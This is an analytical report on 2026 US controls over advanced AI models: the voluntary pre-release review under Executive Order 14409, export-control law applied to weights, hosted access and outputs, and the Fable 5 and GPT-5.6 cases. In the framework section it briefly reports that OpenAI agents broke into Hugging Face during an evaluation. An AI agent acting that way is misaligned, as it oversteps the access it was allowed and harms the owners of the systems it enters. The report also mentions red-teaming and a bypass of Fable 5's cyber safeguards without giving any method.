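# AI Model Release Controls and Export Controls on AI Models, Weights and Computing Power

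## The two kinds of control and why one release can meet both

A developer launching an advanced AI model in the United States can be subject to two kinds of government control. In pre-release review, a government or an outside evaluator examines the model before the public can use it. Under export control, a government decides which people abroad, and which foreign nationals at home, may receive a technology. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review scheme and specified that the scheme does not authorize the government to require a license before a model is released. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that the company needed a license to let any foreign person use Fable 5, a model it had already released to the public.

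On paper the two acts are compatible because of two clauses in the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models, and that section deals only with the review scheme. Section 5(a) preserves the powers agencies already hold by law. These include the Commerce Department's power to control exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The President had promised only that the new review would not become a licensing system, so a model could still need a license under other rules.

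### How a license requirement arises

Whether an export needs a license depends on a combination of facts. In the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) guide *Steps for Using the EAR*, the exporter first identifies what the item is and where it is going, then who will receive it and what they will do with it, and finally what else the recipient does, such as financing a weapons program. If the rules restrict that combination, the exporter needs a license, which is BIS's permission to go ahead, unless a standing license exception applies. An "item" can be a physical good, software or technology, and "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use something else.

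The first question, before all of these, is whether the item is "subject to the EAR". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines the phrase in *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* to cover nearly everything in the United States and everything of US origin wherever it is now, with exclusions for such things as published information and software. BIS has jurisdiction over any item that is subject to the EAR, but the item needs a license only where another part of the rules requires one.

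That other part may be the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), whose first digit gives the category and whose letter gives the type of item. For example, ECCN 6A007 is in category 6, sensors, and the A marks equipment. BIS controls it for reasons of national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. The exporter looks up the destination on a chart of countries and needs a license if there is an X in the column for any of those reasons. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, had their own entry for a while, ECCN 4E091, where 4 stands for computers and E for technology. The entry came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and formally rescinded in November 2026 as part of a new chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

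Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is labeled EAR99. Such an item can still need a license, because BIS also restricts end uses and end users for items both on and off the list. Some of these restrictions name their targets publicly, as the Entity List does. Others describe a kind of use, such as work for the military-intelligence services of certain countries, and the exporter must judge whether a customer is covered. Willful blindness does not protect the exporter, because in its *Definitions of Terms*, BIS counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge and infers that awareness when someone deliberately avoids the facts.

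The November 2026 chip rule applies both methods to the same advanced chips, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sending these chips to Brazil now requires a license because of the destination, unless the buyer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. Sending them to a data center in some other country may require a license because of their use, if the data center supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

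BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter, which its *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024) describes as individual notice of the requirement. The letter sets out which items or activities need a license, how to apply and how BIS will judge applications. It binds only the company that receives it, and a breach carries the same administrative and criminal penalties as any other breach of the EAR. The letter can cover items that were not previously controlled, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). In 2022 BIS sent such letters to chip companies before publishing its October rule on sales to China.

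Letters count as a separate source of license requirements even when they rest partly on a published rule, as the letter in Anthropic's case did on the end-use rule about military intelligence. This is because the exporter assesses its own customer under the published rules, but once BIS sends a letter, it has already decided, and the exporter's opinion of the risk no longer matters.

Nobody can look up a letter in advance. A developer can read the list and the end-use rules, and it can ask BIS to classify its item, which BIS must then do. But even if BIS classifies the item as EAR99, it can still send a letter the following week. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) amended its rules to make clear that a company may not proceed even with a shipment already in transit when the notice arrives.

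Before 2026, these letters mostly covered hardware. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes their regular use for semiconductors and chip-making equipment going to particular parties in China. The June letter was broader in scope than any previously known. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes it as covering exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

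### Pre-release review and a company's own caution

Pre-release review has no comparable body of rules. A developer gives testers early access to a model, and they look for dangerous abilities and try to get around its safeguards, which is called red-teaming. Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), private organizations and its own staff had red-teamed the model for thousands of hours in total.

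Executive Order 14409 defines the American version more precisely and narrowly. The National Security Agency (NSA) sets a threshold on a classified test of cyber capabilities, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". Chemistry and biology capabilities do not count toward the threshold. A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, organizations that the government helps choose and that receive the model before the public.

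Before the order, Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The paper also warns that developers may decline to join the new scheme, that the criteria for a covered model may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to find the risks.

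A company can also choose to hold a model back. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release and gave it to a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and technology companies, as well as the US government. No official had ordered this, and Anthropic was free to reverse the decision. OpenAI's case two months later is harder to classify. The law firm HSF Kramer cites reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a small group of approved organizations. Legally, the decision was still OpenAI's. HSF Kramer doubts how voluntary such cooperation can be when the same government can impose export controls at the last minute. That doubt seems fair, since a developer considering such a request in late June 2026 had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

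### The two regimes compared

| | Pre-release review under Executive Order 14409 | Export control under the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How strong are the model's cyber capabilities, and what precautions should come before launch? | Who may receive this item, where, and for what use? |
| Trigger | The developer comes forward, and the model reaches the NSA's threshold | A listed item, a restricted end use or end user, or an is-informed letter |
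| Decision-maker | The NSA director decides whether the model is covered; the developer decides whether to launch | The Commerce Department, normally through BIS |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Before each export, at any point in the model's life |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding, with civil and criminal penalties |
| Remedy | Stronger safeguards or a staged launch, by agreement | A license, sometimes a license exception, or a change to the requirement itself |

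The last row is the least settled. License exceptions generally do not overcome end-use restrictions, so a company that receives a letter must either apply for a license or persuade the Commerce Department to reconsider. Anthropic first got relief by persuasion. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that a second letter, on June 26, dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5, the more restricted counterpart of Fable 5, but only for a list of named entities, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. There was no published standard for when the department would grant such relief. Four members of the House had requested one eight days before the second letter, in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which also asked who in the administration would decide.

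It is clearer who decides. Under the order, the NSA director consults several other officials before designating a model. The June letter had no interagency review, and BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026).

Both regimes can also apply because of the same concern. The order's review is about cyber capabilities, and Anthropic believed that the June letter was prompted by a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards against cyber misuse. Neither set of rules provides that satisfying the order's reviewers also settles the matter with export officials. The June letter came even though the US government had helped test Fable 5 before its launch. However, Fable 5 never went through the review described in the order, because the framework for that review was not due until August 1.

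### Weights, hosted access and outputs

How much either regime can achieve depends on what the developer hands over. Weights are, in practice, a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and the user sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* stresses that this user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The answers are the model's outputs, which can range from a recipe to working code for breaking into a computer.

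A developer can revoke access to a model it hosts. Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 p.m. and had shut off both models by the end of the day. A developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them, which is the starting point of *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Review before launch therefore matters more for a model with published weights, because a developer can still shut off a hosted model after a mistake.

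Most of the argument in export law is about the distinction between sending weights and giving hosted access. Sending a file of weights to another country looks like an ordinary export because the file crosses a border, whereas with hosted access only prompts and answers cross. For years BIS advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown calls the June letter's departure from that view novel. Hosted access could also give a user something worth controlling without the weights. A single answer might contain information that someone needs to build a controlled item, and a very large number of answers can be used to train a rival model, a practice called distillation.

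### "Release" and "foreign national"

The word "release" has different meanings in AI policy and export law. In AI policy, to release a model is to launch it, and Executive Order 14409 uses the word that way. In export law, section 734.15 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release*, defines it as revealing technology or source code to a foreign person, either by letting them inspect something or by telling them in speech or writing. Calling the launch a "public release" and the export-law event a "disclosure" helps avoid confusion.

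A disclosure and a public release can each happen without the other. An engineer in San Francisco who shows a colleague from Brazil the controlled source code of an unlaunched model has made a disclosure but not a public release. The law treats this as a "deemed export" to Brazil, because under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* the destination is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A company that opens a hosted model to millions of users has made a public release, but it is disputed whether the company has disclosed anything, since no user sees the code or the weights.

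The term "foreign national" can also mislead. Anthropic's statement and most press accounts said that the June letter barred access by foreign nationals, which in everyday speech includes an Indian citizen with a green card. The letter used the term "foreign person", which the EAR treat as a synonym for "foreign national". BIS's definition excludes US citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain protected individuals, such as refugees and people with asylum. It also covers foreign governments, international organizations and companies organized outside the United States, which the everyday phrase does not. A provider that admits only US citizens will therefore shut out green-card holders whom the rule allows, and one that checks only the passports of individual users may miss that its customer is a company in Toronto.

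## Deciding what counts as an export: weights, code, hosted access and outputs

A developer first has to determine whether what it plans to do is an export, because anything else needs no export license, however capable the model is. Even an export may not need a license, since most exports of unlisted items don't require one.

Section 734.13 of the EAR, in BIS's *Part 734*, defines an export in two ways that matter for AI. The shipment rule covers "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", including sending or taking an item abroad "in any manner". The deemed-export rule applies inside the United States and covers revealing technology or source code to a foreign person, or transferring it to them in some other way, but it excludes object code. Source code is what programmers write and read, and object code is the translated version that a computer runs. The shipment rule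 has no exclusion for object code, so a Boston company exports object code when it emails the file to a customer in Toronto, but not when it emails the file to a Canadian in Boston.

The EAR also define "technology" as "information necessary for the 'development,' 'production,' 'use,' operation" or upkeep of an item, according to *Technology Definitions*, a page from DTSA, the Pentagon's export-control office. The information can take any form, and the examples include blueprints, formulae and "models". Mayer Brown traces the word "models" back to at least 1996, when nobody had AI models in mind, so it is weak evidence that the definition covers them. More importantly, information only counts as technology in relation to an item that it helps someone make or use. Information that does not meet the definition is not subject to the EAR, with a small exception for the rules on foreign boycotts.

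### Sending weights abroad

A developer that copies its weights to a server in Ireland has exported them, even if it owns the server and nobody in Ireland looks at the file. An engineer who flies to Dublin with the weights on a laptop has also exported them, because the rule covers taking weights abroad as well as sending them.

A foreign company that rents servers in the United States to train its own model is exporting when it sends the finished weights home, because everything in the United States is subject to the EAR. To address this situation, BIS told cloud companies in January 2025 to treat it as a warning sign if certain customers headquartered abroad wanted help training a very large model. The text is in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* in AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

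Under an exception in section 734.18, sending, taking or storing unclassified technology or software is not an export if the file stays encrypted from end to end, to a federal standard or an equally effective one. No third party may have the means to decrypt it, and nobody may intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo. A developer can therefore keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Ireland without exporting them. It probably cannot run the model there under this exception, because chips normally need unencrypted weights and the exception covers only sending, taking and storing.

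### The list entry for weights, 2025–2026

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, applied the list entry for weights, ECCN 4E091, to closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations and exempted open weights. Sending the controlled weights to any country required a license unless an exception applied.

eCFR's *Part 774—The Commerce Control List*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, shows how developers were supposed to count. Fine-tuning counted toward the total, but collecting the training data did not. BIS gave the example of a simple network layer with N weights. Each piece of training data takes 2N operations on the way forward through the layer and 4N on the way back, so training on D pieces of data takes 6ND operations. By the same arithmetic, a model that uses all of its one trillion weights on every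 token, or fragment of text, would just cross the line after training on 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26

The threshold could also have risen as open models improved, because the entry exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best open one. A model built on an open model came under the entry only if the additional training exceeded both 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25 percent of the training total.

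BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights that foreign companies trained abroad on advanced chips subject to the EAR. Fine-tuning or compressing such a model did not remove it from BIS's jurisdiction.

No developer ever had to comply with the rule. It took effect on January 13, 2025, but did not require compliance until May 15. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS announced on May 13 that it was rescinding the rule.

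Entry 4E091 was still in the regulations when Anthropic received its letter on June 12, 2026, although commentators on the letter wrote as though it no longer existed. The Harvard Law Review essay dates the rescission to May 2025, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says that President Trump rescinded the rule "immediately" on returning to office. But only the announcement dates from May 2025. The eCFR still listed 4E091 on August 12, 2026, and BIS's own copy of the regulations still included the rule on foreign-trained weights five days later. Morrison Foerster reports that the entry disappeared only when the new chip rule took effect on November 19.

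This weakens one point in the Harvard Law Review essay, which finds it unlikely that the Commerce Department could have used the control list instead of a letter, because the entry was gone. The entry, 4E091, was still available for the weights of a large enough closed model. To use it, BIS would have had to break its public promise not to enforce it, and it would have gained little, because the entry covered the weights and not the use of a hosted model. When BIS created the entry, it wrote that the rule placed "no new restrictions" on access through apps and application programming interfaces (APIs), which other software uses to send prompts to a model.

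Since November 19, model weights have had no entry of their own on the list. Sending them abroad is still an export, but they are now EAR99 unless another entry covers them. The most likely one is ECCN 4D004, which covers software "specially designed" or modified to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software", roughly meaning code that gets past a computer's defenses to take data or control. A general-purpose model would be hard to describe that way, but a version fine-tuned to write such code would be much closer.

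### Showing code or weights to a foreign employee

The rules are clearest for source code. Showing it to a foreign employee in the United States is a deemed export, and the company needs a license only if sending the code to the employee's country would require one.

Weights are harder to classify. The deemed-export rule covers only technology and source code, and weights are not source code, since no programmer writes them, so the rule covers them only if they are technology. Rozenshtein thinks they are, calling them "the actual technology item itself", and the Harvard Law Review essay agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a disclosure of technology. BIS took the same view when it put 4E091 among the list's technology entries. Weights can also be read to fit the definition of technology, since nobody can operate a model without them.

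However, in the same 2025 rule BIS described AI models as "software programs". If weights are just part of a program in the form that a computer runs, they resemble object code, which a company may give to a foreign colleague in the United States without making a deemed export. The list entry had settled the question for the largest closed models, and its removal gives companies more room to argue that weights are software. Treating weights as technology still seems the better reading, because when the administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, it objected that the rule stifled innovation and did not dispute that weights are technology.

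Inspection counts as a disclosure only if it reveals the technology to the employee. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS (2016) explained in the rule that set the current definitions that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily enough, and that "potential access" is not enough either. So an employee whose account could open the weights, but who has never opened them, has received nothing. Copying the weights to the employee's workstation, however, is probably a deemed export even if nobody ever examines them, because the rule covers "otherwise transferring" technology as well as revealing it.

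Section 734.19 requires a person who hands over "access information" to have the same authorization they would need for the technology itself, if they know that an unauthorized disclosure will result. BIS defines access information as anything that lets a person get encrypted technology or software in unencrypted form, such as a decryption key, network access code or password. Giving a foreign colleague the key to encrypted weights could therefore require a license if giving them the weights would. A login that only lets the colleague chat with the model does not decrypt anything for them, and leaves them in the same position as an outside customer.

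### Prompting a hosted model

Suppose a Canadian in Toronto sends a prompt to a model running in Virginia. The shipment rule applies to items that leave the United States, and here only the model's output has left the country. If the Canadian is in Boston instead, the test is whether the provider has disclosed or transferred technology or source code, and the user has seen neither the code nor the weights. On the plain wording, giving someone access to a hosted model is not an export in either case, although the model's output might be.

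Three BIS advisory opinions on cloud software, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, support that reading. According to Mayer Brown, companies across the industry have relied on them, and they were still on BIS's website in June 2026.

Advisory opinions do not have the force of regulations, and under section 734.3(d) a company may not rely on one as a determination that its item is "subject to the EAR". But the cloud opinions address the separate question of whether an activity is an export, so that limit does not by itself rule out relying on them.

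The 2016 rule supports the same conclusion, since a user who might learn something about a model's technology has not yet had it revealed to them. A skilled person can slowly and imperfectly recover source code from object code, but the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that if the possibility of recovering source code does not make sharing object code a deemed export, the possibility of copying a model through its answers should not make access to the model one either.

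This argument is good for the user in Boston but much weaker for the user in Toronto, because sending object code out of the country is an export. The comparison with object code still favors the government in one respect, because a hosted user receives only the program's output and not the program itself.

The strongest evidence may be the 2025 Diffusion Rule, which the essay discusses only in connection with the list. In that rule, its most recent for advanced models, BIS controlled where the weights were kept but deliberately did not restrict apps and APIs, because it wanted people around the world to keep using the models. Congress has also acted as if BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access.

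#### Distillation

The best practical argument for treating hosted access as an export is distillation. If a rival can reproduce much of a hosted model's ability by training its own model on the answers, keeping the weights in the United States does little to protect that ability. The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that the Commerce Department will argue for this reason that access is equivalent to disclosure, and notes that Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of extracting its models' capabilities.

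Distillation does not move the weights. The rival trains new weights, which may not even fit the original model's architecture. The government also cannot easily say that the provider disclosed the original weights, because the answers do not reveal their values. It could argue instead that the answers are technology, since they are information that the rival needs to develop its model. That argument is more plausible for a million answers collected for training than for a single answer about a tax form. But the rival would have to need the answers, not just find them convenient, and even then the control list has no entry for information used to train AI models. Without an entry, the answers would be EAR99, and BIS would need an end-use rule or a letter to require a license.

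When BIS wrote 4E091, it included counting rules in the eCFR that covered distillation. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. Suppose a laboratory used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model mostly on answers from a closed model that had taken 2 × 10^26 to train. The laboratory's own training would have been well under the threshold, but the total would have been at least 2.2 × 10^26, so the new weights would have been controlled.

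BIS dealt with distillation by controlling the resulting weights and did not treat the original provider's answers as exports of the original model. This does not prove that BIS lacked the power to do so, but it makes the distillation argument look like a reason to write a new rule rather than a reading of the existing one.

#### Software keys

The government has another textual argument, which neither the Harvard Law Review essay nor Mayer Brown discusses. In December 2024, BIS added a provision on software keys that give users "the ability to use" software. A key has the same classification as the software and needs the same authorization. A license requirement that takes effect after the first sale also applies to later keys.

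A customer must get a key to use a model through an API. If the model is software, the provision could be read to cover that key. That reading would let the government control access without showing that anyone had seen the weights.

This reading is clever but probably wrong. The provision treats the key as accompanying software or hardware that has itself been exported, and refers to "the initial export" of the software together with its key. An API customer never receives the software. BIS also wrote its assurance about apps and APIs only a month later, which would be strange if it had just made every foreign customer's API key a controlled item. The provision is still a better basis than distillation for arguing that hosted access is an export, because it at least concerns permission to use software.

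### The model's answers

Rozenshtein avoids the question of whether the user has received the model by focusing on the answer, which the user has certainly received. If the answer contains information necessary to develop or use something that the EAR cover, such as software for cyberattacks, it is arguably technology that the provider has sent. When the user is abroad, the answer has left the country. When a foreign user is in the United States, the disclosure rule covers "oral or written exchanges", and an answer on a screen looks like a written one.

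Whether this works depends on what the model's answer contains. Most answers are about things like essays, recipes and spreadsheets, and either fall outside the definition of technology or concern items that nobody needs a license to export. Published information is generally outside the EAR too. Cyber capabilities are the serious test because they were what worried the government in June.

ECCN 4D004 covers tools that generate, control or deliver intrusion software, but apparently not intrusion software itself, since a note to the entry lists the two separately. A single working piece of attack code written by a model is therefore not necessarily covered, but a complete system for delivering attack code to its targets may well be. If it is, the model's output is controlled software, and the government would not need to argue that it is technology.

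The other entry, 4E001.c, covers technology for developing intrusion software. A detailed explanation of how to turn a particular flaw into a working attack could fit that description. BIS controls this technology for national security and anti-terrorism reasons, although a license exception covers many destinations. The entry excludes "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response", so a provider whose model helps a software company find and repair its own flaws has a good case that the entry does not cover the model's answers.

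It is less clear how much of an answer must be specific to a controlled function for the answer to count as technology. The EAR use both "necessary" and "required", although Mayer Brown contrasts the EAR's "required" with the "necessary" in the statute's definition of technology. The EAR's own definition of technology uses "necessary", but the General Technology Note, which governs much of the list, uses "required", meaning only the part peculiarly responsible for the controlled function. Under that stricter test, ordinary programming advice would not count merely because an attacker needed it. The entry for intrusion software does not mention the note, although the paragraph two places above it does, so a provider cannot be sure that the stricter test applies.

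The Harvard Law Review essay argues, against Rozenshtein, that the June letter named the models, not particular answers, and identified no controlled item that the answers would help someone build. It adds that an answer that does not exist yet is only "potential access". These are good objections to using the outputs argument to block a whole model, but they do not apply when a foreign user asks for controlled information and gets it.

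Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign access would need a further, factual argument that the provider's filters cannot stop the dangerous answers. If they can, the law on outputs supports filtering and licensing those answers while everyone else keeps using the model. This would still be a heavy burden for providers, because an exporter does not have to know what it is sending for Section 734.13 to apply. An answer could therefore count as an export even if no employee had read it.

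### Decision table

In the table, "settled" means the regulations or BIS's explanation of them answer the question. "Arguable" means their wording could support treating the act as an export, and "unsupported" means doing so would require a new rule or a strained reading. An act marked as an export needs a license only if another part of the EAR, or a letter, requires one.

| What happens | Status | Deciding point |
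|---|---|---|
| A developer sends unencrypted weights to a server abroad | Settled: an export | An item has left the country, even if the developer owns the server |
| A developer stores an encrypted backup abroad | Settled: not an export, if it meets every condition in section 734.18 | The exception does not clearly extend to running the model |
| A foreign employee in the United States reads unpublished source code | Settled: a deemed export | The rule names source code |
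| A foreign employee in the United States receives a copy of closed weights | Arguable, and probably a deemed export | Weights must be technology, and no list entry now classifies them that way |
| A foreign employee could open the weights but never has | Settled: not a disclosure | BIS does not count potential access |
| A foreign user prompts a hosted model | Unsupported as an export of the model | The user receives neither weights nor code; the software-key provision is the best contrary argument |
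| A rival collects answers to train its own model | Unsupported as an export of the original weights | The rival makes new weights; BIS once controlled those instead |
| A hosted model gives a foreign user an ordinary answer | Unsupported as a controlled export | The answer is not technology, or relates to nothing that needs a license |
| A hosted model tells a foreign user how to develop intrusion software | Arguable, and the government's strongest case on outputs | ECCN 4E001.c may cover the answer, subject to its exclusions |

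## Going through US review before release

Hosted access to a model is hard to describe as an export, so the first federal process most developers of advanced models encounter is the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409. Section 3 of the order sets out the steps, and a separate framework contains the working details. The White House finished the framework in the summer of 2026 and has kept it private.

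### The steps in section 3

The developer starts the review process. Under section 3(b)(i) of the White House order, it can ask the government whether a model "under development" counts as a covered frontier model. The section gives officials no power to demand a model, and it doesn't require the developer to tell them that one exists.

Whether a model meets the threshold depends on the NSA's classified test of cyber capabilities. The NSA director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may therefore not know in advance whether its model meets the threshold, and that the public can't comment on the criteria, as it usually could on a federal standard.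 A developer can run its own hacking tests, but it can't compare its scores with the NSA's threshold.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Those terms are worth reviewing before opting in. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive model details could attract attackers, and that participants may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results.

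The 30 days are counted back from the date trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Many summaries get this wrong. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, for example, describes a review 30 days before public release. The mistake may come from an earlier draft of the order, which asked for access at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026).

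A company that plans to release a covered model to the public 30 days after handing it to the government may not be allowing enough time. The order requires no minimum or maximum length for the trusted-partner stage. If a developer hands over a model on September 1 and the government uses the full 30 days, trusted partners can have it on October 1, but the public could get it the same day, a month later or never.

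The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. Section 3(b)(iii) lists two purposes for early access: promoting "secure innovation" and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. It includes no criteria for who qualifies and no rule for what happens if the developer and the government disagree. Ropes & Gray expects the choice to have commercial consequences, since some companies would get the most capable models before their competitors.

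Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have used the order to create a licensing system, even without section 3(c)'s bar on mandatory licensing, because the order invokes no statute that would allow one, and that courts would have stopped an attempt. Section 5(c) has received less attention but is worse for developers, because it says the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials kept a developer's model for 40 days or let its details leak, the developer could not rely on the order in court and would need a separate agreement or another law for protection.

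### The unpublished framework

On August 3, 2026 a White House official said that the administration had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 the White House held an industry meeting, which Meta and Nvidia also attended, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

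The companies in the room had sent back changes to the draft, but they did not get to keep a copy of the final document. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that the White House did not let them scan or photograph it, so they are working largely from memory. The order classifies the NSA's benchmark but not the framework. The White House official responded that officials would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

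The public knows about the framework's contents only from people at those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. That leaves out open-weight models. The definition also seems to differ from the order, under which cyber capability is the only test. "National security risks" could include help with biological weapons, and a model could pass a fixed cyber threshold without being state of the art. The framework defines neither "state-of-the-art capabilities" nor "national security risks", so nobody outside the process can say whether it adds conditions to the NSA's threshold or only describes the models likely to meet it. One person told Axios in September that the definition amounts to the government telling companies that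 they know when they are making a new frontier model.

Axios also reports that reviewers would keep models in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and that officials from various parts of the administration would take part. It adds that during the 30 days, "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan reads this as a limit on the developer's own staff. If so, it would be a serious demand, because developers use unreleased models in their own work, and most proposals for regulating AI have left that use alone. But the sentence could equally refer to government employees. The order requires protection against insider risk when the government gets access, and one would expect the government to impose logs and secure storage on its own reviewers. A developer should find out which employees are meant before it agrees to a review.

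Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are as close to launch as possible. This makes the results more relevant, since further training could change what an early version can do. But it leaves the developer less time to fix any problems the reviewers find, and the review happens when a delay would be most disruptive.

The framework has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents a model causes before release. The gap became more obvious after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation in July. In September, people in the industry still had basic questions, including how to approach the government and who would review their models. Companies outside the meetings knew even less, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry that they will stay out of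 the review because they don't know enough about it.

Officials told companies at the August meeting that they would hold a public event about the framework later that month. But the text was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News, and on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) came out. The paper listed several unknowns, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Conner also asked whether it stops developers from sharing unreleased models with foreign governments. No published version and no report of a change had appeared by early December.

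### CAISI's testing agreements

A second route into government testing is older and better documented. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has agreements with five developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reports. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on May 5, 2026.

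Under these agreements, CAISI tests models before and after public release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, so testers can measure what the model could do if someone later got around the safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies can take part.

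Executive Order 14409 neither mentions nor ends CAISI's agreements, so a developer can be in both arrangements at once. The agreements are for measurement and research, and NIST describes no capability threshold, 30-day period or role in choosing a model's first customers. The order adds all three and gives the main decision to an intelligence agency. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is only one of the bodies that officials had to consult.

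It is unclear which office a developer should contact about the review. The Commerce Secretary has designated CAISI as the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems, but the framework reportedly splits the review among several offices. The practical course for any of the five developers is to keep working with CAISI and ask in writing whether CAISI's tests count toward the order's review. The developer should not assume that they do, or that government testing protects a model from export control, since it did not protect Fable 5.

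### GPT-5.6 as a trial run

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through review while officials were still writing the framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (June 25, 2026) reported that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch.

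OpenAI announced the model the next day. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and was limiting the launch at the government's request. About 20 companies got access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

OpenAI's own tests may explain why officials were interested. On ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, the largest version of GPT-5.6 was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back in April, while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the components of an attack, but it did not assemble a working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach the "critical" level for cyber risk in its safety policy. The company had also used more than 700,000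 hours of computing time, measured on Nvidia's A100 chips, to search automatically for ways around the safeguards.

OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the companies' participation with the government, while Axios reported that the government had approved the partner list. This difference matters to the question of who controls a release. Neither account states whether officials removed any companies from the list.

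The limited stage lasted 13 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported. Those 13 days correspond to the order's partner stage, and the government's 30 days would have ended on June 26, before that stage began. But the match is loose because the NSA's threshold was not due until August, so officials could not have been applying the finished procedure. There is no public account of what they tested or what satisfied them.

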